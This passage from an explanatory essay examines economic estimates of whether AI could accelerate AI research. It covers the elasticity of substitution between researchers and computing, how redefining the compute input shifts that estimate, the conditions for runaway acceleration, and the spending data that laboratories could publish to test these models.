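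Better models have the opposite effect, because the same chips then do more research. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying the computing used for AI work by a measure of the model's capability raised to a power, γ, which they put between 0.15 and 0.3. Each extra point on the capabilities index then raises research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes to AI work. If that share is 5 per cent, each point adds between 0.75 and 1.5 per cent, at most a tenth of the 15 per cent needed for acceleration. AI work would have to take at least half of all research spending for each point to add 15 per cent.

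This estimate is hard to reconcile with the engineers' survey. For the formula to give 9 per cent a point, AI work would have to be 30 to 60 per cent of spending. Either the engineers greatly overestimated their gains, or a cheap tool is raising their productivity by far more than laboratories' spending on it would imply. Cost minimisation rules out the second explanation in the long run, but it could easily hold for a year or two while a company learns to use a new tool.

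### Can computing replace researchers?

The index measures past growth correctly whether or not computing can replace researchers, because the spending shares change as firms respond to prices. Forecasts do depend on whether one can replace the other. If AI systems supply much more research labour while the number of chips stays fixed, the gain depends on how well the extra labour makes up for the limit on experiments.

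The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily firms substitute between researchers and computing. When researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, firms use σ per cent more computing per researcher. If σ = 0, they use the two in fixed proportions regardless of price. This illustration assumes that research labour rises tenfold, computing stays the same, and researchers initially account for a third of spending.

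| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 2.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 0 | none |

Below 1, there is also a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labour can raise effort by more than half.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, the earliest from 2014. They compared research computing per employee with the ratio of pay to the rental price of computing. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies were using far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a firm uses six times as much computing per person.

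Whitfill and Wu then tried a different definition of the computing input. As AI models grow, an experiment close to the size of the best model needs more chips, so they counted how many such experiments a laboratory could run, dividing its research computing by the computing in its training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

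The two estimates stayed far apart in most of their checks. They were 1.49 and −0.77 on data from 2020 onwards, and 2.30 and −0.01 on DeepMind alone, where the pay data are best. The high estimate is less secure than the low one. It dropped to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently, just low enough to imply that people and computing are complements rather than substitutes.

The low estimate also has a problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments is the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

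Using the wrong fraction wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if the ratio stayed fixed, but a ratio that changed over time could distort it. The ratio also varies between companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6 per cent of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

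The choice of definition also affects the growth of effort. If research computing grows 3.3-fold a year and the computing in leading training runs grows fourfold, the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run falls by about a sixth each year. If staff doubled each year, effort would then grow by 11 per cent a year instead of 2.8-fold, and the return to research would be above ten. Few researchers would accept a return that high, and laboratories learn a lot from small experiments. But if part of the work needs full-size runs, growth in chips overstates growth in effort by an amount nobody has measured.

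Whitfill and Wu also show that the condition for runaway acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, runaway acceleration requires a return to research greater than 1, the threshold that Davidson and Epoch AI use. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because constant human effort would then be enough to cause runaway acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but leaves shortages of experimental compute for later work.

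### The figures that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for their yearly research spending and a price index that each company builds from its own pay and computing costs. A company knows what it paid for chips and whether it hired better people or just paid more for the same ones, so its index could replace the guesses behind the 20 per cent fall. They also ask for spending on experiments and on AI work, by research area and year, and for the computing used to train models since 2024, which would improve the estimates of algorithmic progress.

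To test whether computing can replace researchers, a company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster their teams would move with double the researchers, double the computing, or double both.

A manager's estimates of the extra progress from doubling researchers, doubling computing and doubling both would give a rough estimate of σ. If the manager expects 15 per cent more progress from doubling researchers and 30 per cent more from doubling computing, then at σ = 1 doubling both should give 1.15 × 1.30, or about 50 per cent more. An answer of 80 per cent would mean that each input contributes much more when the other grows with it, so σ is below 1. An answer of 40 per cent would put σ above 1. Managers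 may guess badly, but they have seen projects delayed by a lack of chips and chips left idle for lack of staff, which the yearly totals for four companies don't record.
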